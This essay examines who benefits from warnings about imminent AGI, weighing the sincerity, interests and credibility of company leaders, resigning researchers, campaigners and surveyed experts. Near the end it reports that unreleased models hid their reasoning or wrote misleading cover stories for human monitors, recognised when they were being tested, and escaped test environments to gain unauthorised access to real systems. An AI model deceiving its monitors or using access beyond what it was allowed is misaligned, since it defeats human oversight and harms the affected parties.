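# Who benefits from warnings about imminent AGI, and how those warnings shape political attention

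## What the warnings say, who gives them, and what is in dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all cognitive work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have told the public for several years that they expect to build such systems soon and that the result could be catastrophic. The best-known examples are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. There is now a political dispute over whether to treat these companies' statements as information, salesmanship or some of each.

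In this dispute, a warning is a public statement that advanced AI is near and may cause grave harm. The gravest harm in these warnings is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. Hype is talk that makes a technology seem more powerful or closer than the evidence supports. A statement can be both a warning and hype. For example, a chief executive who announces that his product may soon outthink every living person is warning the public and also boasting about the product.

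### How loose the word "AGI" is

Definitions of AGI vary even within one company. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* takes this to require both breadth across many kinds of work and enough autonomy to do the work without a human directing each step. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* reports that OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft instead defined AGI as systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit. A company could meet only the profit test with a hugely popular assistant that replaces few workers, or only the charter's definition with a system it gives away.

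Whether OpenAI had reached AGI once mattered commercially, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology ran only until that point. The two companies dropped this clause in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. On 3 September OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". At the same briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", from which Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. Days before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called it "an irrelevant marketing term" at best, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dated the arrival of AGI to March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims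 GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. So a warning that AGI is "near" may concern something that other people in the industry think already exists.

### What "imminent" means at the end of 2026

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three predictions that people tend to conflate when they call AGI "imminent". The first is that AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, a feedback loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second is that this loop will quickly produce superintelligence, and the third is that superintelligence will transform the world very shortly after it arrives. Someone can accept the first prediction while doubting the other two.

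The companies mostly talk about the first. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that recursive self-improvement was not inevitable but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for", and that it might raise the risk of humans losing control. Daily Sabah reported the same month that OpenAI had given a date for it, March 2028.

The shortest prominent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a small research group outside the companies. It uses two milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" beats leading human experts at virtually every task, which comes close to superintelligence as defined above. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts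 that the first milestone will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately and substantially slows development. It gives a 35–65% chance that the second will arrive before 2028.

In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the AI Futures Project, moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change. Then METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI risk, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research. It estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even the most aggressive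 of their August forecasts had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. When they kept only the model runs that matched it, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher, a higher bar than automated coding, fell to February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

Outsiders cannot fully check the main input. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. The public is therefore relying on METR's judgement about data held by a company with a stake in the conclusion.

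In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorses METR's findings, then uses the same evidence to argue against the forecast. He argues that METR studied how much AI speeds up AI research, so its findings don't settle whether a superhuman AI researcher would soon lead to AI that beats experts in every other field, where a shortage of data might slow progress. He also thinks extra computing power for experiments, which METR did not rule out as a cause, explains a good part of the acceleration.

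In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported that the latest model made them 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up frontier models. OpenAI asked its own researchers what share of headcount they would give up to keep frontier AI rather than fall back on an older model, and the median answer was 40%. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

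Between the two stands the blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, who puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Other sceptics object less to the predicted date than to the concept of AGI itself. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is a science-fiction term and that its rise to become the dominant topic is "very, very harmful". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, class AI with electricity and the internet. They expect it to matter a great deal but reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species. Narayanan was still defending that view in October 2026, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026).

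### The pause letter and the extinction statement

Two documents brought the warnings to a wide public in the spring of 2023. The first, dated 22 March, was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risks from AI. Its signers asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They described an "out-of-control race to develop and deploy ever more powerful digital minds", as quoted in Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, founded Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the organisers did not want a ban on all AI research or on systems already on the market.

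More than 30,000 people signed the letter, according to Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024). MIT Technology Review's *What's changed since the "pause AI" letter six months ago?* (2023) lists Bengio, Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among the famous signatories. Musk went on to run his own AI company, xAI. The pause did not happen, and Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected companies to stop. He blamed a "race to the bottom" among them.

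On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published the second document, a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of three frontier developers signed it after not signing the pause letter: Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Bill Gates and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, also signed. The statement contains no policy, deadline or duty for any company, which may be why people with such different interests signed it.

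### Who warns, and what they stand to gain or lose

Company heads have the most to gain and lose from these warnings. In January 2026 Amodei published a 38-page essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* summarised. He expects there may be a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two, and asks readers to picture 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He lists AI companies themselves among the dangers and concedes that this is "somewhat awkward" for the head of one to say. Ten months later Anthropic made the largest share offering on record. An investor who believed the essay had reason to think the shares valuable. But the scrutiny Amodei asks for would fall on his own company, which could also lose business if the warnings frightened customers or legislators.

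Employees who warn while still in their jobs keep their pay and usually their shares, so they largely gain or lose with the company. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay alongside GPT-6 Astra describing AI development as an experimental process that often surprises the developers and yields results "harder to interpret". Tom's Hardware found the timing "a little suspect", since cheaper rivals were putting pressure on OpenAI's prices. A more junior employee who said the same thing without the company's approval would risk losing their job.

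People who resign give up a salary and sometimes shares, and may gain an audience. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in mid-2024, in what Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls a dramatic split, and then founded the AI Futures Project. He testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. His standing now depends partly on whether his forecasts come true. People who resign may also still own shares in another AI company. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026, before his shares there had vested, but still held shares in his earlier employer, OpenAI, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*.

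Hinton is the most prominent of the scientists outside the companies. He helped found the methods behind today's AI, won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and left Google in 2023 to talk openly about his fears, as Kiến Thức's *Cựu chuyên gia Anthropic cảnh báo rủi ro AI trước năm 2030* recounts. A scientist in his position gives up a well-paid post and risks his reputation among colleagues, but gains fame outside his field and perhaps influence over what governments fund. Jordan told Cerf that no step in Hinton's argument for superintelligence is credible, but he credited Bengio with doing practical work on safety.

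Campaign groups want the companies stopped or slowed. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, protesters stood outside its San Francisco headquarters and called for a ban on developing models that can build their own successors. Such groups depend on donors and volunteers, and fear can bring in both, but the groups lose credibility if the disaster doesn't happen when they said it would. They share the companies' predictions but are hardly their allies. Daily Sabah reported that the "Stop AI" movement dismisses the labs' safety commitments as empty words.

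### The claims in dispute

*The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) summarizes the critics' case, which is that technology "prophets" present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. This case combines several claims, and each could be true while the others are false. Most of them can be made about either motive or effect, and these can differ, since a chief executive may be sincere in giving a warning that also raises his company's valuation.

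One claim is that warnings raise money for AI companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that the promise of imminent AGI is central to the companies' pitch to investors and keeps funds flowing into ever larger data centres.

Gary Marcus, an academic and frequent critic of AI hype, told reporters in June 2026 that the labs' talk of a slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing." OpenAI and Anthropic had just filed preliminary applications to sell shares to the public. Jordan told Cerf that a listed company that misses its targets can tell shareholders it was busy saving humanity.

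A second claim is that AI companies use the warnings to shape regulation. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win government rules that would sideline its competitors, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun has made similar arguments. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends rules or regulators towards its own interests and away from the public's. Critics who make this accusation often cite Altman's 2023 proposal that governments license the most powerful models.

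The third claim is that warnings draw attention away from present harms. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, says the real danger is "in the present", in job losses, expanded surveillance and growing concentrations of power. The AI Now Institute argues that talk of AGI gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI that already affects their citizens. The institute's fear that the warnings will lead to too little regulation conflicts with Sacks's fear that they will lead to too much.

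Fourth, critics say warnings make governments want the technology. A minister who hears that a machine could outperform every scientist and general may conclude that the country must have it first. The AI Now Institute argues that talk of existential risk reinforces the idea of an arms race in which the United States must keep dangerous tools from China, and it links this thinking to increasingly aggressive export controls.

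The opposing claim is that the public is better off warned. Amodei says he wrote his essay to "jolt people awake", and he argues that society can manage the danger only if AI leaders and governments are candid about it. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe, and they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Neither could happen unless the public knew the reasons. Warnings can benefit the public even if some of the people giving them also benefit, but only if the danger is likely enough to matter and people who hear of it in time can do something useful about it.

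## Whether a warning from an interested party can be believed

The heads of AI companies profit when the public thinks AI is powerful, and many critics treat this as a reason to ignore their warnings. A roofer who tells a homeowner that her roof is about to leak is in a similar position. He will earn money if she believes him, but he may well be right. He may also be sincere but wrong, perhaps because he has spent twenty years looking at bad roofs. The homeowner has to ask whether he is sincere, whether he gains from the warning, and whether the roof is about to leak, and answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others.

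People who argue about AI often fail to separate whether a company benefits from a warning, whether its executives believe it, and whether it is true. Critics note that Anthropic stood to gain from looking powerful before its share sale, and infer that its executives don't mean what they say or that the danger isn't real. Defenders reply that the executives obviously mean it, and infer that the danger must be real.

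Profiting from a warning doesn't prove that the person giving it is insincere, because people tend to choose work that fits their beliefs. Someone who thinks AI will transform the world has a reason to found an AI company, and then makes money as other people come to agree. Nor does profiting from a warning prove that it is false. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* reports that in June 2026 Amodei called for binding regulation and wrote that "the risks are clearly here". His company filed to sell shares the same month. The filing gives readers a reason to check his claim more carefully, but it doesn't settle whether the claim is true.

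A sincere warning can still be wrong. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that Silicon Valley has spent years cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose inventions nobody else can comprehend, and that these men now seem to believe it. On his account, the people giving the warnings are honest but mistaken.

Reassurance can be profitable too. LeCun, who says he isn't worried about extinction, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Anyone who dismisses Amodei's warnings because he has money at stake should dismiss LeCun's reassurance for the same reason, and would then have neither opinion to consider.

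### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. Cheap talk can still be useful when speaker and listener want the same thing. A passenger who tells the driver that the light is red has no reason to lie. But if the speaker gains from being believed even when the statement is false, the listener learns little, because she would probably have heard it whether or not it was true. A costly signal is an act that is credible because someone who did not believe the message would lose too much by doing it. The standard example in this debate is an employee who quits and gives up shares.

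Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much the difference matters:

P(danger | warning) = P(warning | danger) × P(danger) ÷ P(warning)

Here P(warning) counts every case in which the warning would occur, dangerous or safe. All the figures in the example that follows are invented.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is dangerous. Out of 1,000 such cases, she expects 100 to be dangerous and 900 to be safe. Suppose also that a neutral speaker warns in 80% of the dangerous cases and, by mistake, in 10% of the safe ones, which makes 80 correct warnings and 90 false alarms. When the listener hears this speaker's warning, she should raise her estimate to 80 in 170, or about 47%.

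Now suppose the speaker sells AI. He would warn in 95% of the dangerous cases, but also in 80% of the safe ones, because the warning makes his product look impressive. He gives 95 correct warnings and 720 false alarms, so the listener's estimate rises only to about 12%. Suppose instead that an employee who would lose a lot by resigning would still do so in 20% of the dangerous cases and 2% of the safe ones. That gives 20 resignations in dangerous cases and 18 in safe ones, so the estimate rises to about 53%.

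| What the listener observes | How often, if AI is dangerous | How often, if AI is safe | Ratio | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral speaker warns | 80% | 10% | 8 | 47% |
| A speaker with an interest warns | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 12% |
| An employee resigns at a cost | 20% | 2% | 10 | 53% |

The strength of a signal as evidence depends only on how many times more likely it is if the danger is real than if AI is safe. Most employees in the example stay even when the danger is real, but a resignation is still stronger evidence than a neutral warning because it would so rarely happen if AI were safe.

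The interested speaker's warning is very weak evidence, but it still raises the listener's estimate of the danger slightly. It would be a mistake to hear a chief executive warn of catastrophe, notice the profit motive and conclude that AI must be safer than one had thought. The chief executive's silence would be much more informative. He keeps quiet in only 5 of the dangerous cases and 180 of the safe ones, so it would cut the listener's estimate to below 3%.

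Nobody knows the real figures. Most of the argument over particular warnings is about the "if AI is safe" column, which shows how likely the person giving the warning would have been to say or do the same thing if there were nothing to fear.

### Alexander's case that there is no plot

The best-known defence of the warners is *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026). He isn't neutral, because he helped Kokotajlo's group write its *AI 2027* scenario. He says cynics accuse the companies of using the warnings to hype their product, distract people from present harms or capture the regulators, and he calls all of these stories "clearly false". He argues that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb", that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies.

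For the outside experts, Alexander relies mainly on *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, a 2024 survey by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. The survey covers people who had published at leading AI venues, and he notes that most of them are academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72% thought safety research deserved a higher priority.

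Frightened people may be more likely to answer such a survey. In the 2023 round, 15% of the researchers contacted took part, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace describes the other rounds as very similar in method. She has decent replies to this concern. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and not risk, and nearly everyone who started the survey finished it. In 2023 the median answer to the extinction question was 5%, both overall and among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so people with a passion for the subject can't have produced that result.

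The wording of the question matters more. In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was put. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who saw the plainest version gave a median estimate of 5% but a mean of 16.2%. A minority with very high estimates must have pulled the mean up.

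Grace treats these answers as rough guesses, useful mostly because they show that some people who work in AI are worried. Expertise in building AI may not help much with forecasting its dangers. Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many highly skilled machine-learning researchers have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety.

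So the surveys show that the worry extends well beyond the companies, but it is less clear whether outsiders are "just as" worried. In 2023, AI Impacts found a median of at least 5% among both academics and people in industry. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the frontier-lab staff that it would lead to explosive growth. Outsiders seem to share the companies' general fear more than the specific prediction the companies now stress, that AI will soon be improving itself.

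Alexander also cites Hinton and Bengio as experts with no tie to a major AI company. That description fits Hinton a little less well, since he worked for Google until 2023, but he has nothing to sell now. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He added that nobody knows how to estimate the chance.

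#### What the leaders said before they had companies

Alexander's second argument is stronger. He links to a 62-page record, dated 27 October 2013, of a conversation in which Amodei debated how to deal with the dangers of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei didn't work in technology. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he told a podcast that he hoped the organisations building AI could be made to cooperate on safety. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

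A fear expressed in 2013 was not invented to help a share sale in 2026, so the leaders did not make the whole thing up. But they may still consider business when choosing the timing and emphasis of their warnings. Altman's emphasis has changed. By November 2023, when OpenAI was famous, he was saying that he didn't think everyone would go extinct and that things were going to be great.

Not all the leaders have Amodei's history, either. Alexander quotes The New Yorker's account of a 2017 presentation in which Page Hedley, OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, described how rival labs might form a coalition to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

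Amodei's long record of concern is evidence that he is sincere, but it also makes his present warnings weaker evidence about present AI. He was already worried in 2013, before any of today's systems existed, so he would quite likely be giving warnings in 2026 however those systems had turned out. In the invented example, his figure in the "if AI is safe" column would be high.

People who changed their minds are more informative. Bengio, who spent decades developing the technology, turned to activism in 2023 and has said he once expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to start a safety nonprofit, had long considered the danger high, but the timing in his September 2026 warning was new. He said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s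 human extinction warning*).

#### Whether the plot would be foolish

Telling customers and legislators that a product might kill them is certainly odd marketing, which makes a deliberate plot look dumb. If it worked well, more of the technology industry would probably do it, but most of the largest firms have taken the opposite line. In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and in 2023 Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". This is evidence against an industry-wide scheme, but weaker evidence against one at Anthropic or OpenAI, which had no older business to protect and needed investors to believe in something that did not yet exist. Companies also do foolish things, and even if the warnings would be foolish as a secret plan, they can still benefit people who never planned to gain from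 them.

### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of data. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the posts the next day in support of a ban on superintelligence.

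Coxon anticipated the charge of hype, writing that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that "This is not a marketing stunt." He added that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. If he is right, the companies' leaders are more afraid than their public warnings suggest. Coxon had worked alongside them, and his account supports their sincerity, but it leaves open whether their fears are justified.

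#### What he gave up

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares. He told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation" (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). Alexander guesses that the shares would have been worth millions of dollars. If Coxon had only wanted attention, he would have made more money by waiting two more months to get the shares and then protesting.

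However, he still held shares in OpenAI, which would gain value if his posts made AI look more powerful and lose value if they brought about the slowdown he wanted. He also became famous, which can lead to a career in campaigning, and the value of that would offset some of what he gave up by resigning. Nonprofits struggle to match a frontier developer's salary, though, so he probably still lost much more than he gained.

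#### What he disclosed

He disclosed very little new information. He produced no internal documents, and he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. When WIRED asked him whether the company was cutting corners, he replied, "No, not yet." According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which summarises his interview with The Wall Street Journal, he had left OpenAI for Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for caution, and he found its efforts sincere. He had concluded that no company could safely build AI that surpasses humans unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down.

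Most of this was a forecast about what competition would do to the companies. His one observation from daily work was that models now recognise when researchers are testing them and reason about this, a problem the companies' own researchers had already discussed openly. He gave no evidence of wrongdoing, which disappointed people who had hoped for a whistleblower in the usual sense.

#### His colleagues' support

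Two senior employees still at Anthropic backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team (alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote that staff really do believe AI could kill all humans. He himself put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He also wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, stressed that he was speaking for himself and wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

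Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs, so they lost less by posting than Coxon did. But Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is hard to read as salesmanship, because the company was preparing to sell shares and he was telling prospective buyers that it did not know how to make its main product safe. Nolan also reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow down automated AI development.

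#### The charge that the publicity was arranged

Sacks argued on the *All-In* podcast that the announcement was less spontaneous than it looked. The Wall Street Journal published its story at 7:46 p.m. Eastern time, 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, so its reporter must have known in advance. Coxon's account on X had almost no history. Parker Thayer, who investigates political funding, found that the first three people to share the post with comments did so within about 15 minutes and all worked for groups campaigning on AI. They were Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, and Kokotajlo.

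The Journal's timing shows that Coxon planned his exit and spoke to a reporter first, as people often do when they want an announcement noticed. The campaigners may also have had advance notice, or they may just watch for this kind of news all day. Either way, Coxon still gave up his shares, and planning for publicity is no evidence that he doubted what he wrote.

Sacks also suggested that Coxon may have joined Anthropic already intending to resign publicly. If so, his resignation would reveal nothing about the company, because he would have left whatever he saw there. The evidence for this is thin: a fellowship at a London network for people in political technology, and a scholarship of roughly $20,000 in 2022 from a programme linked to a large funder of AI safety work. By the time he resigned, he had also spent well over two years at OpenAI, which makes a plan to resign from another company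 less likely. Coxon told the Fox News presenter Bret Baier that he had worked with no one.

#### Sincere and still an advertisement

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, replies to Coxon in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising". AI's risks may be real, and so may the rewards of a trillion-dollar share sale. He argues that the warnings help to sell AI, "intentional or not", because investors or customers who hear that a technology could end civilisation will assume that it can handle routine tasks such as office email.

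Most of Alexander's evidence doesn't address this argument. The 2013 transcript, the surveys and the resignations all concern what people believe, whereas Serazio is talking about how their words affect an audience. But Serazio offers no measurement of how customers or investors react, only a plausible account of why they might.

### What employees say anonymously

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published eleven weeks after Coxon left, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at both companies. They told her that many employees no longer believe the most powerful unreleased models can be safely released. They also said that these models had become difficult and perhaps impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning altogether or wrote a misleading "cover story" for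 the humans monitoring them.

Some of the employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. They also debated keeping the best models for internal use only. Several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and people who knew what a release would mean feared that executives would put profits first. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that a model can still be dangerous when only the company's own staff use it, and that it might move more slowly or hold off, even at a cost to itself.

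Anonymity makes this testimony more credible in some ways and less in others. Unnamed sources gain no fame and can speak without the company's approval, which removes two of the usual motives for exaggeration. But they also risk less than Coxon did, and readers can't find out how many of them own shares, or whether the two dozen are typical of staff or just the most alarmed. "Many employees" could mean a tenth of the research staff or most of it. The strongest reason to take the report seriously is that so much of it embarrasses the companies. A marketing department might want the public to hear that a model is too powerful to release, but it probably wouldn't want them to hear that the executives can't be trusted with it.

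### How many independent witnesses there are

How much many warnings should raise a listener's estimate depends heavily on whether the people giving them formed their views independently. In the invented example, one neutral speaker raised the listener's estimate from 10% to 47%. A second neutral speaker who reached the same view independently would raise it to about 88%, but if he only repeats what the first speaker told him, the estimate should stay at 47%.

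Anthropic's staff are frightened of AI partly because of who chooses to work there. Frontier developers attract people who already think AI will be enormously powerful, and Anthropic's founders set it up with safety as its stated purpose. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy has less reason to apply. The staff's agreement with one another is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement would be among people who hadn't been selected for it. Some selection also works in the other direction, since the most frightened people often refuse to work at these companies.

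Selection also affects how strong a piece of evidence a resignation is. If a company hires mostly believers, more of them will resign in protest even when there is nothing to fear. If that rate in the example rises from 2% to 10%, a resignation leaves the listener only 18% confident that the danger is real, instead of 53%. The number of employees who might resign matters too. Suppose a hundred employees each have a 2% chance of quitting in protest although AI is safe, and each decides independently. At least one of them will then quit 87% of the time. News that someone has resigned is therefore almost no evidence of danger unless the listener also knows how many resigned out of how many. Alexander mentions "dozens" of people who have left to raise the alarm, which is more than one or two isolated cases but still a small part of the industry's workforce.

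Some of the witnesses also have financial connections. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropy associated with the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn, lists recommended grants for 2025 of $516,000 to Encode AI and more than $2 million to the AI Futures Project. Staff of both groups were among the first to spread Coxon's post. Tallinn also led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021. Critics reasonably object when journalists present such groups as wholly independent of Anthropic.

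But a shared funder doesn't mean the groups speak for Anthropic. Kokotajlo's group wants the whole industry to pause, which would be very expensive for anyone who owns Anthropic shares. Funders usually pick organisations that already agree with them, and Kokotajlo had shown what he believed before he had a group to fund. When he left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he risked losing about $2 million in shares. It is still sensible to count the network of campaign groups as closer to one witness than to five. The 1,580 researchers in the AI Impacts survey are harder to discount this way, because the organisers wrote to researchers individually and each answered alone.

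### Evidence that does not depend on the speaker

Knowing who benefits from a warning can't establish whether AI is likely to kill everyone. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, complains that the predictions are too vague to prove or disprove. She is a former OpenAI safety engineer, so people who have worked inside the companies don't all share the same fears. In the same report, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project imagines a superintelligent system tricking a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, answers that having a design isn't enough to make a virus. He says the sequence, temperature and order of steps all have to be right, and the attempt would most likely fail.

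Larsen and Xing are arguing about biology and about how capable a future system would be, and a reader can weigh what they say without knowing who pays them. The same is true of incidents that leave evidence outside the AI companies. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. One of the victims was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and its account of the break-in doesn't depend on OpenAI's honesty. The break-in is direct evidence that developers don't fully control the systems they already have, though it is far less serious than extinction.

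## Whether calling a product dangerous helps to sell it

Critics described AI companies' warnings as advertising long before Serazio did. In 2023 Altman told interviewers that people should be happy OpenAI was a little scared of its own technology. The Los Angeles Times columnist Brian Merchant replied that OpenAI did not need to worry about scaring off customers, because it was selling them "the fearsome power that your service promises", as quoted in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*.

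The same article recalls an older argument about Facebook by the journalist Joseph Bernstein. After the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election in 2016, many people blamed the consultancy Cambridge Analytica for swaying voters through Facebook. Bernstein pointed out that this alarm supported Facebook's sales pitch, since advertisers would love to use "a machine that can persuade anyone of anything".

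Bernstein's argument works because the ability that frightened the public was the one Facebook was selling. Some warnings about AI also describe an ability that customers would pay for. In January 2026 Amodei said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, which an employer could read as a sign that AI would lower its wage bill. But when a company warns that its model may escape human control, it describes something no customer wants.

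Parmy Olson noticed in April 2026, in The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, that Altman and his peers were talking less about extinction than in 2023 and more about lost jobs and cyberattacks. The evidence at the time did not yet support the talk of lost jobs. Olson cites a survey of 6,000 executives in the US and Europe, published that March, in which 90% of businesses reported that AI had not affected employment over the previous three years. Some customers still found the talk useful. Olson says several large companies, including Jack Dorsey's Block, used it to justify layoffs, and Altman himself complained about "AI washing".

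### From danger to price

The argument that calling a product dangerous helps to sell it has three steps, each of which can fail. Listeners infer that a dangerous product must be powerful, then that a powerful product must be valuable, and so they pay more for it or for shares in the company that makes it.

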